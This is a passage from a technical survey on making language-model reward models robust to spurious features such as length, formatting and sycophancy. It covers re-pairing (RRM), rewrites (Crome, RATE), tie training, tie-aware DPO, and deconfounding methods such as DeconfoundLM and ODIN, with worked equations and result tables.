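One can also construct pairs without rewriting anything. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, pair existing answers with prompts they were not written for. Singhal and colleagues' random pairing was a simpler version of the idea. For each prompt, RRM (robust reward model) borrows the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts, then labels pairs by these rules:

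| The two answers | Label |
|---|---|
| Both belong to the prompt | The original label |
| One belongs to the prompt | That answer is chosen |
| Neither belongs to the prompt | Tie |

Each prompt has two answers of its own and four borrowed ones, which yield eight new pairs of the second type and six ties. Most of these are too easy to be useful for training, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half and kept the pairs on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the 700,000 original pairs gave 2.4 million in total.

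An answer full of bold type may have won under its own prompt, but it loses in the added pairs when the prompt is a different one. As a result, no feature of the answer alone reliably predicts the label in those pairs, whether or not the developer has thought of that feature. To test this, Liu and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then added it at random to candidate answers and had each reward model pick the best. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model trained on the same altered data.

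RRM's added pairs dilute the influence of features such as length on the predicted preference, but they need not remove it, because the original pairs stay in the training set with their imbalance intact. The paper's theoretical claim that training on the added pairs removes any causal influence of these features is therefore stronger than the method justifies. The added pairs also don't teach the model to recognise errors, since an answer on the right topic is preferred to one borrowed from another prompt whether or not it is correct.

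### When a rewrite changes more than its target

One objection to using rewrites instead of unaltered, borrowed answers is that a rewrite never changes only one attribute, and the published examples support this. In the album example, "You're right" became "You are absolutely correct", so the longer version is also more effusive. Some of Kim and colleagues' length rewrites turn prose into bullet points, which also changes formatting, a second nuisance attribute.

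A longer version also tends to say more. To illustrate verbosity, Bharadwaj and colleagues show a one-sentence answer on the benefits of exercise beside a padded version that adds jogging and cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and an effect on cortisol. Someone who preferred the padded version might have wanted that information. The paper's example of vagueness has a similar flaw, since the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one has eight points with headings. A reward model that picks the vague answer may be responding to the headings.

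Rewrites that change content can also have the wrong effect. Kim and colleagues train the reward model to prefer each original answer to its same-length rewrite because they assume the rewrite is worse. But one of their rewrites of the album answer names two hit songs and correctly identifies the albums they came from, and many readers would consider it better than the original.

A reward model could also learn to pick the preferred answer by recognising the rewriting model's style. In all 214,000 of Kim and colleagues' same-length pairs, the original is labelled as better than GPT-4o-mini's text. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer. Crome is less exposed to this problem because its rewrites are labelled as preferred when they improve an answer and as rejected when they make it worse.

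The checks vary widely in strength. Kim and colleagues trained their classifier on the same pairs it would filter, and they labelled each pair by the instruction used to produce the rewrite. If GPT-4o-mini habitually drops a fact when it shortens an answer, the classifier learns to label such rewrites as preserving the meaning. The classifier rejected about 1% of the rewrites or fewer. This is some evidence that it had learned to recognise the instructions, but little evidence that GPT-4o-mini had followed them.

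Crome reuses an answer and its rewrite by putting them under an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so the difference in quality disappears, while the differences in length and phrasing remain. If an improved answer is also longer, the original pair trains the reward model to favor both changes, and the tie counteracts the preference for length.

Srivastava and colleagues compared these ties with two kinds that need further rewriting. One pairs an answer with its paraphrase, and the other rewrites the rejected answer until its content matches the chosen one. All three kinds did better than no ties. The ties using unrelated questions had the best RewardBench average, and the content-matched rewrites did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's rankings stay the same after paraphrasing, stray punctuation and other changes that preserve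 meaning. So imperfect rewrites can still be useful training data.

Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes that changing an answer's quality never changes a nuisance attribute such as length. It therefore does not cover the hardest cases, like a proof that gets longer when its gaps are filled.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a correction for these side effects. Their aim is to measure how much a reward model responds to an attribute, and their method compares two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with its original. For a short answer:

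1. Ask a language model to make the answer longer and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to make the longer version shorter again and change nothing else.
3. Subtract the reward of the second rewrite from the reward of the first.

For a long answer, the order is reversed. The average over many answers estimates the effect of length. If the language model fixes typos whenever it rewrites a text, both rewrites are free of typos, so the fixes don't affect the estimate.

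Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When the review was rewritten again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

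The same correction also changes the estimated effect of length. One sample answer, about the history of shooting games, was a careless lower-case comment that scored 0.117. The longer rewrite was also tidier and scored 0.155. Shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.147, so most of the gain came from the tidying. Across the eight randomly drawn length examples that the paper prints from this dataset, the average effect of length is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight examples are weak evidence, but the full results show the same pattern. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from naive measurement.

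The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that those effects add to the reward without interacting with the target attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model asked to lengthen an answer adds information and a model asked to shorten one does not. The second rewrite may also not fully reverse the first. In another sample, the first rewrite expanded a terse note that solid-state drives come in smaller sizes into an explanation, and the shortened version still explained more than the original. The two rewrites then differ in length by less than intended, so the method underestimates the effect of length.

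Length bias persists in some reward models even after double rewriting. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to make their test pairs, the Skywork models still favoured the longer version 60% of the time, against 34% for people. The models and people saw the same text, including any information the rewriting added, so the disagreement is real even if its cause is uncertain. The paper's prompt for removing structure is also word for word the same as its prompt for removing flattery. This may be only a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt, the structure was never removed from the versions that were meant to be plain.

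Double rewriting costs about $60 for 25,000 film reviews, which is cheap enough for routine use. But Bharadwaj and colleagues used it only for their test pairs and trained on single rewrites. Nobody can measure how faithful a rewrite is, so Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples. When they did, they found that GPT-4o had answered questions it should have rewritten, and had inserted "annoyingly" into a neutral question about folding clothes to make it negative.

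### Effects on the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the human majority, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people favoured the rewritten version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores barely changed. The averages conceal very different results for the five attributes:

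| Attribute | Change in how often the model favours it | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Training weakened the models' preference for all five attributes, as expected, since the answer with the attribute always loses in the training pairs. This brought the models closer to human preferences where they had favored the attribute much more than people did. For structure, the models had already matched people's preference, and for sycophancy theirs had been weaker, so training moved them away from human preferences on both. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. A single model trained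 on length, jargon and vagueness together kept most of the gains, but its RewardBench score fell by about 0.9 points.

RRM and Crome aim at broader improvements. Two groups have tested RRM on Gemma 2 9B, in each case with a reward model that reads both answers and picks one:

| Training data | Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 mixed pairs (Liu and colleagues) | Ordinary | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.61 |
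| | RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.15 |
| UltraFeedback (Srivastava and colleagues) | Ordinary | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| | RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| | Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

Chat Hard, which contains the trickier chat comparisons, is the only category that improves in both RRM experiments. Safety improves in one and declines in the other, while reasoning declines where safety improves and improves where safety declines. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain why reasoning did not improve in one experiment, but not why it fell by four points. Training on over a million added pairs in which topic alone identifies the better answer may have made the model less sensitive to correctness. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that RRM's re-pairing works.

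Crome's largest gains over RRM are in safety and reasoning, where its rewrites supply direct examples of better and worse content. It also ranked answers more accurately than the other two on 21 of reWordBench's 23 kinds of change. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the rewrites for these results. When Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, wrote them instead, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6, so part of the benefit depends on a capable rewriter. When an ordinary scoring model replaced the pairwise one, Crome scored 65.8 on Chat Hard, below RRM's 69.2.

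Matched pairs can also be used to correct a reward model without further training. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of good answers and reward-hacking counterparts to find how the reward model represents the difference between them, then edits the final layer so that the score depends less on that difference. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did.

### Policies trained on the rewards

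Two of the four methods have results from trained policies. Liu and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write five answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Both evaluated their policies with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if the answers were equally long. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the opponent and Kim and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat, so the win rates are comparable only within each experiment.

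| Experiment | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, best-of-64 | Ordinary | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| | RRM | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| RRM, DPO | Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| Kim and colleagues, PPO | Ordinary | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| | Trained on constructed pairs | 36–37% | 31–33% | 1,072–1,118 |

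For the DPO policy, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points and the plain win rate by two, while making answers 29% shorter. This is a real improvement, since the padding had evidently added little, but it is smaller than the 19-point rise suggests. Best-of-64 gives stronger evidence of better judgement, because the plain win rate rose by more than five points while the answers became much shorter. Leaving out the ties changed little, with a length-controlled win rate of 51.73%, so the pairs of relevant and irrelevant answers accounted for most of the gain.

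Kim and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their reward models show almost no ability to judge answers. The ordinary model scored 48.6% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, and the two fully retrained on constructed pairs scored 48.6% and 50.6%. On a set of human comparisons in which the much shorter answer had won, retraining raised accuracy from 25% to about 50%. This removed the preference for length but left the models choosing at about chance level.

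Yet the policies improved. The plain win rates are noisy, since three runs of the starting model ranged from 22% to 32%, but the length-controlled gain is well outside that range. The gain also persisted, at lower levels, in repeat evaluations with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models. The length of the answers halved, which must explain part of the improvement. A reward indifferent to length would not obviously cause this, so the new reward models may have favoured brevity in the texts the policy produced. The ordinary reward model's result is also puzzling, because it strongly favoured long answers but PPO left the policy's average length unchanged.

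Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome by best-of-n sampling and trained no policy. When each reward model chose from 32 candidate answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. The ratio was about two to one at every number of candidates from 4 to 32, so the advantage held as selection became stricter. Bharadwaj and colleagues evaluated their reward models only on fixed answers. Their method reduced the reward for structure, which people also liked. This could make a policy's answers worse, and their tests would not show it.

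## Training on ties

A developer who always labels the plainer of two equally good answers as chosen can overshoot and teach the reward model to penalise length or formatting. Moya and colleagues, whose equations describe how unwanted weights arise, propose flipping a coin instead. Their method, tie training, has three steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in nuisance attributes.
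2. Pick the chosen answer in each pair at random.
3. Mix these ties with the ordinary preference pairs and train with the usual loss.

### Why a random label teaches anything

Random labels don't indicate which of two tied answers is better, but they train the reward model to score the two equally. If the model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69 whichever one the label favours. If it scores the longer answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13 when the label favours that answer and 2.13 when it favours the other, for an average of 1.13. Because the average loss is higher with a gap, training shrinks the gap until the scores are equal. Labels that always favour the shorter answer would go further and train the model to score it above the longer one.

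In the linear model, labeling ties by coin flip makes the average difference between their chosen and rejected answers zero, so ties add nothing to μ. If the two answers match exactly in quality, Δc is also zero, and ties add only to Σss, not to Σcc or Σcs. The larger Σss makes the loss rise more steeply as the attribute's weight moves away from zero.

### The equations with ties mixed in

Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data and σ² the average squared attribute difference in the ties. The weights then settle where

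[αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie] θ = (2α/β) μ.

Σ_tie is zero except in the attribute's own entry, which is σ². Dividing by α shows that the ties add (1 − α)σ²/α to Σss. They act like a penalty on large weights that applies to the attribute but not to quality.

In the running example with μs = 0.3, suppose half the data are ties and σ² is 5. Σss rises from 1 to 6, and the equations become

θc + 0.5 θs = 0.8
0.5 θc + 6 θs = 0.6.

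The attribute's weight falls from 0.267 to 0.035, and the weight on quality rises from 0.667 to 0.783. An extra unit of the attribute now raises the score 4% as much as an extra unit of quality, down from 40%. The weight on quality rises because quality now accounts for wins that the attribute had helped to explain.

Moya and colleagues also bound the shrinkage. If λ₀ is the attribute's Σss in the ordinary pairs, then

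new weight / old weight ≤ αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²).

The bound here is one sixth, and the actual ratio is 0.13. A σ² of 5 is generous, since tied answers would then typically differ in the attribute more than twice as much as ordinary pairs do. With σ² = 1, the attribute's weight falls only to 0.114. By comparison, the same number of equally contrasting pairs drove the weight to −0.8 when the answer with less of the attribute always won.

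Ties also shrink negative weights toward zero. Balancing the labels in the running example gave the attribute a weight of −0.533, and adding the ties with σ² = 5 would bring that to −0.070. A developer could use ties to reduce the penalty on length that balancing can create.

The shrinkage is guaranteed in this model when there is only one attribute. With several, the theorem needs an extra stability assumption, and it limits only a combined measure of the weights, so one of them can still grow. Suppose annotators put a weight of 1 on length and 0 on lists, and length and lists correlate at 0.8 but neither correlates with quality. Ordinary training recovers these weights. If half the data are ties that differ only in length, again with σ² = 5, the weight on length falls to 0.07 but the weight on lists rises to 0.75, because lists now act as a proxy for length. The ties have to vary both attributes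 to prevent this.

### Ties that are not quite equal

Real ties will differ somewhat in quality, so labelling them at random also penalises the weight on quality. In the next table, the ties in the running example have a quality difference that is unrelated to the attribute and has mean square τ².

| τ² | Weight on quality | Weight on the attribute | Attribute relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
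| no ties | 0.667 | 0.267 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.035 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.041 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.068 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.090 | 71% |

Small errors do little harm, as Moya and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with τ² = 0.1 and σ² = 5. But when the supposed ties differ in quality as much as in the attribute, training on them makes the reward model rely more on the attribute relative to quality.

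Two answers can also be equally good overall when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. In principle, training on such ties does no harm, because a reward model that weighs accuracy against clarity correctly already scores the two answers equally, and the training helps correct a model that doesn't.

### The neural network and the hotels

Moya and colleagues added ties to the training data of the neural network that had learned to rely on a shortcut feature. The second item in each tie had the same quality features as the first, with the sign of every nuisance feature flipped. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy with the correlation reversed rose from about 0.25 to 0.7, and accuracy on data like the training data held steady. The benefit appeared only with larger training sets. The network still used the nuisance features. Its accuracy was about 45 points higher when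 they agreed with quality than when they conflicted, down from about 70 points.

In the hotel experiment, ties were pairs of hotels of nearly equal value. One hotel, picked at random, got the most attractive lobby size, building age and other irrelevant details, and the other got the least attractive. The researchers added enough ties to the 5,000 ordinary pairs to make up 30% of the total. They also tried ties in which the irrelevant details followed each hotel's true value, so the details differed little between the two hotels.

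| Training data for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Details track value | Details unrelated to value | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

The gain of 22.5 points under reversal did not lower the score on familiar data. More than half of the gain also appeared with the low-contrast ties, so some of the benefit may come from random labels regularizing the model in general rather than from the contrast in the details. The details still influenced the tie-trained model, since a model that ignored them would score about the same on all three tests.

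In a separate sweep, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, about half the 22.3-point gain from making them 50%. When only a tenth of the ties in the 30% mixture had high contrast, accuracy still reached 81.7%.

### Choosing which ties to use

Ties differ in how much they teach. In October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out how to pick the most useful ones. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and use it to score every candidate tie. Let m be the margin, meaning the difference between the two answers' scores, and d the difference in their nuisance attributes. Averaged over both possible labels, the gradient of a tie's loss is

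(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

If the model already scores the two answers equally, m is zero, so the gradient is zero and the tie doesn't change the model. For example, a tie between a long and a short answer has no effect on a model that already ignores length.

How far the weights move depends on both the gradient and the ordinary pairs, which limit the change. A tie's influence accounts for this limit and measures how much adding the tie with a small weight would reduce the nuisance attributes' contribution to score differences. Some ties have negative influence and would increase that contribution. For small changes the influences add up, so the best set of k ties is the k with the largest influence. In a linear simulation, influence correctly predicted whether a single tie would help or hurt 99.8% of the time.

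Computing influence requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, which are expensive for a language model. A cheaper method ranks ties by the size of the margin, ignoring its sign. If the attribute differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary data, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to

m · tanh(m/2).

By this formula, a tie with a margin of 2 is worth about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2.

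The researchers tested both rankings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a new version of the hotel problem. The other used real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, in which the safe answer was always preferred and usually contained more copies of a blue diamond emoji. Each tie in this task paired a safe answer with the same text without the emojis.

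| Test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, details unrelated to value | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, details reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, unrelated to safety | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Under reversal, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones on hotels, and 500 did better than 750 on emojis. Ranking by full influence, which takes more compute, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. Selection also helped Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another family, but that test was a single run. With 500 ties and reversed hotel details, the selected set reached 62.6% and the random set 27.2%.

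Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on data where the shortcut works. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on familiar emoji data fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, though accuracy on hotels did not fall. The results also depend on where training starts. The models in the table were trained from scratch on ordinary pairs and ties together. When the researchers instead continued training the existing hotel model on all the data, accuracy under reversal reached only 80.2%. The average squared margin on held-out ties was 32.8, compared with 27.4 without any ties and 0.48 when training from scratch with ties.

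Selection saves only training time, because someone still has to build the whole pool before ranking it. It may also be risky if some of the ties are false. A large margin can mean that the model is relying on a nuisance attribute or that one answer really is better, so ranking by margin would tend to pick out the false ties. These experiments could not reveal that problem because every tie was built from two answers with the same content.

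### Who decides that two answers are equal

A tie records a judgement that two answers are equally good, so it reflects any bias the judge has. If annotators give quality a weight of 0.667 and the attribute a weight of 0.267, they will call two answers equal when the one with an extra unit of the attribute is worse by 0.4 units of quality. A reward model that has learned these weights already gives the two answers the same score, so training on the tie doesn't change the weights. The attribute's weight stays at 0.267 however many such ties the developer adds.

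This limits what developers can expect from the cheapest source of ties, pairs of responses that their annotators could not rank. Training on these pairs can reduce the weight a reward model gives to length, formatting or tone when that weight comes from measuring quality badly, but it cannot correct a preference for those features that the annotators share.

Ties can work better when a more careful judge picks them. If annotators label the ordinary pairs quickly and experts with more time decide which answers are tied, training on the ties will reduce the reward model's weight on features that look good only at a glance. Features that also fool the experts will keep their weight. This arrangement is plausible, but neither paper on tie training tests it.

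A judge who recognises that two answers are nearly equal should not simply name the better one, because the closer the answers are in quality, the more a slight preference for length or polish decides the verdict. Choosing between them by coin flip avoids this bias.

Ties can also reduce the weights on attributes that nobody has named, if the tied answers happen to differ in them. That would be an advantage over rewriting one chosen attribute at a time, but it is also untested. In the neural-network, hotel and emoji experiments, the researchers knew every nuisance attribute and varied all of them in the ties.

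Evidence from natural preference data is indirect and mixed. Crome's ties improved its reward models, but RRM's ties made little difference to the trained policy. The theory doesn't cover RRM's ties, because the two answers in each tie come from different prompts and usually differ in content as well as style.

### Giving ties a label of their own

Instead of flipping a coin, one can tell the model that a pair is tied. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with two older models of paired comparison that allow three outcomes. In the first, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, an answer wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold a:

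P(A wins) = σ(m − a), P(B wins) = σ(−m − a),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set a to log 3, about 1.1, so that two answers with equal scores tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With a lead of two points, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and the rest are ties. The second model, from Davidson in 1970, divides the probabilities by a different rule.

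Under both models, training on a pair labelled as a tie pulls its margin towards zero, as choosing the winner by coin flip does on average. For small margins, the pull is one and a half times as strong as with a coin flip in the Rao-Kupper model and half as strong in Davidson's. The bigger change is that the model no longer has to treat a tie as a win for one of the responses.

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring member of each pair as the winner, made the policies worse at nearly every distance from the starting model. When they labelled the tied pairs as ties instead,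 the policies performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model. In the published version, they also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

The drop in performance under ordinary DPO suggests that tie training, which uses the same loss, could also hurt performance. This evidence is indirect, because the labels were not random and the tied translations were not chosen to differ in a nuisance attribute. Translations with nearly equal automatic scores may also differ in real quality, and when they do, training on them as ties weakens the weight on quality.

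Developers often discard close pairs, as those of Llama 3 did. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained only on clear pairs usually gave one version in a held-out pair of tied translations a preference probability close to 0 or 1. The standard deviation of its margins on tied pairs was 13.2. Adding ties to ordinary DPO reduced this to 4.8, and labeling them explicitly as ties reduced it to 1.3 with the Rao-Kupper model and 2.0 with Davidson's. Explicit labels thus did more than ordinary ones to stop the policy from strongly favoring one of two equal answers. The experiments did not reverse any correlation at test time, so it is unknown whether explicit labels would also do more than coin flips to remove a nuisance attribute.

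## Modelling the attribute while the reward model is trained

Weights, rewrites and ties all change the training pairs. A developer can instead leave the pairs unchanged and give the reward model a separate term for the nuisance attribute, so that this term, rather than the quality score, captures the attribute's influence on the labels. The idea comes from regression analysis, where the nuisance is usually outside the text, such as a price or a date. It is harder to apply to length, which is part of the text.

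### Partialling out

The usual starting point is the partially linear model:

outcome = g(text) + α · (nuisance variable) + noise.

The function g can take any shape, and only the nuisance variable must enter linearly. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of a rental site that wants listing titles that attract bookings. Titles with the word "affordable" have done well in the past, but cheap listings get more bookings whatever their titles. A model that ignores price may therefore learn to advertise a luxury riverside property as affordable.

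To find out what the word itself contributes, one can partial out the price:

1. Predict bookings from price alone, and keep the residual, which is the part the prediction misses.
2. Predict from price whether the title contains the word, and keep that residual too.
3. Regress the first residual on the second.

The slope in step 3 is the effect of the word among listings with the same price. In the running example with μs = 0.3, the same steps give quality a weight of

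2 × (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.667,

which is what the two joint equations gave.

The second step is easy to skip, but skipping it can make the reward model penalise the attribute. On its own, the attribute predicts the label with a weight of 0.6. If a developer subtracts all of that from the labels and then trains an ordinary reward model on text that still contains the attribute, the model learns a weight of 0.667 on quality and 0.267 − 0.6 = −0.333 on the attribute. The subtraction removes too much because only 0.267 of the 0.6 was due to the attribute itself, and the rest was due to quality that correlated with it. Balancing produced the same penalty for the same reason.

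Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, uses flexible models such as neural networks for the two predictions. Flexible models also fit noise, so the method splits the data, trains the predictors on one half, computes the residuals on the other, and then swaps the halves. Without this step, called cross-fitting, a predictor that had memorised the outcomes would leave residuals close to zero. Because the method takes residuals from both predictions, small errors in them affect the final slope only through their products and squares, so errors of 10% distort it by something like 1%. The method still needs data on every variable that influences both the text and the outcome.

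### Monday answers and old headlines

Loghmani first tested what happens without a correction. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question site for academics, answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. Question scores show the same pattern and rise and fall with the number of views, so the likely cause is traffic rather than better writing.

Loghmani put "Happy Monday!" in front of every Monday answer, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen, and fine-tuned a language model with 360 million parameters. After supervised training, which imitates the answers regardless of their scores, 13.7% of the model's answers to 3,000 new questions contained "Happy", close to the one in seven expected from the data. After DPO on the pairs, 21.2% contained it.

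The imbalance behind this increase was small. When only one answer in a pair came from a Monday, it won 958 times and lost 887 times (52% to 48%). Some of the increase may have another cause. The share of answers containing "Monday" rose only from 9.1% to 11.8%, so many of the additional answers with "Happy" probably lacked the full phrase. Loghmani did not run a control that added the phrase to random answers, which would show how much DPO increases the phrase when it has no link to the scores.

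A second test measured how well a reward model can learn from historical data. The news site Upworthy had shown different headlines for the same story to randomly assigned visitors and recorded how often they clicked. Loghmani trained one reward model on 24,842 pairs of headlines from these experiments, and another on a single headline from each experiment with its click rate, which is the kind of record most companies have. Both models were then tested on picking the better headline in new randomised comparisons. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the first scored 0.82 and the second 0.74. The second model was trained on only about a quarter as many headlines, so the gap cannot all be due to the lack of randomisation.

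The historical model also needed more regularisation than its validation data suggested. A penalty on large weights of 18,000 gave the lowest error on held-out history, but a penalty of 50,000 gave the best ranking in the randomised comparisons. Click rates varied from month to month with the site's traffic, and the held-out history contained the same variation, so a model that had learned this variation looked better on that data than it was.

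### When the nuisance depends on the text

Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates α, subtracts α times the nuisance variable from every outcome, and trains the reward model on the remainder. To test it against a known answer, Loghmani took real sports headlines and made up their outcomes. The sentiment s of a headline stands for its quality, and p is the popularity of its topic:

y = s + 0.1p + noise.

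In the first version of the simulation, p depends on the team in the title (1 for a West Coast team, 2 for a central one and 3 for an East Coast one) plus noise. In the second, popularity also falls as sentiment rises:

p = team − 10.5s + noise.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = s + 0.1 · team − 1.05s + noise = 0.1 · team − 0.05s + noise.

At a fixed level of popularity, one more unit of sentiment raises the outcome by 1, but in the raw data more cheerful headlines do slightly worse. Loghmani trained reward models on these outcomes in several ways, optimised a policy against each with reinforcement learning, and measured the average sentiment of the headlines each resulting policy wrote. Before optimisation, the average was 0.476.

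| Reward model trained on | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity falls with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Observed outcome | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Observed outcome, with popularity in the prompt | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Observed outcome, with popularity in the final layer | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| Outcome corrected by DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |

Giving the reward model the popularity figure helped in the first version but hardly at all in the second. A regression with exact measurements of both variables would have recovered the correct effects, 1 and 0.1. But the reward models had to infer sentiment from the text, while they received popularity as a number that already included sentiment with its sign reversed. They probably used popularity as a substitute for sentiment and underestimated the effect of sentiment itself.

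An ordinary regression of the outcome on popularity would misjudge α for a similar reason, so Loghmani used an instrumental variable, which shifts the nuisance variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. Loghmani does not name the instrument, but the team's region would work here if headlines about both coasts are equally cheerful. Suppose popularity is 2 points higher for East Coast teams than for West Coast teams, and the outcome is 0.2 higher. Dividing 0.2 by 2 gives α = 0.1, and subtracting 0.1p from each outcome leaves only sentiment and noise.

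Whether that subtraction is right depends on why popularity falls with sentiment, and two possible explanations produce exactly the same data. Loghmani suggests that sad events may draw a larger audience. If so, a more cheerful headline about the same event leaves the audience unchanged, and the true effect of sentiment is 1. But if the gloomy headlines themselves attract readers, making a headline more cheerful lowers popularity by 10.5 points per unit of sentiment, which more than cancels the gain. The total effect is then −0.05, so the uncorrected reward was right and DeconfoundLM trains the policy to write headlines that do slightly worse.

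Length raises the same question whenever a fuller explanation is what makes an answer longer.

### ODIN and its discarded output

An answer's text determines its length, unlike a listing's title, which can appear with different prices. In the partially linear model, g can therefore absorb length completely. A model that adds 0.3 × length to g predicts the same labels as a model whose g already includes that term. No amount of data can distinguish the two, so any method for length needs an extra rule for how much of the reward to attribute to length and how much to g.

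Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, chose the rule that the quality score must not correlate with length. Their reward model has two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, which are two weighted sums (with weights W_Q and W_L) of the same internal representation. Training minimises the total of three losses:

- ranking: −log σ([r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen)] − [r_Q(rejected) + r_L(rejected)])
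- length: |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)
- orthogonality: |W_Q · W_L|

The ranking loss is the usual one, applied to the sum of the outputs. In the length loss, ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, so training pushes the quality output towards zero correlation with length and the length output towards perfect correlation. The third loss keeps the two outputs from using the same directions in the representation. After training, the developer discards the length output and optimises the policy against r_Q alone.

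Applied to the running example, the rule produces a familiar number. If quality and length correlate at 0.5 across the batch, as they do across the pairs, r_Q can have zero correlation with length only if its weight on length is minus half its weight on quality. The outputs become

r_Q = 0.667 × quality − 0.333 × length, and r_L = 0.6 × length.

They add up to the ordinary fit of 0.667 and 0.267, but discarding r_L leaves a reward that penalises length as much as the one balancing produces.

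A real reward model can also satisfy the rule while still favouring longer answers. A batch contains many prompts, and adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't affect the ranking loss. The model can therefore give low scores to all answers on prompts that usually get long answers, but still score the longer answers to each prompt higher. This may have happened in the original experiments, which used Vicuna 7B and about 22,000 training examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the model still ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly when the longer answer was preferred (down from 86.8%), compared with 45.4% when the shorter answer was preferred (up from 39.3%).

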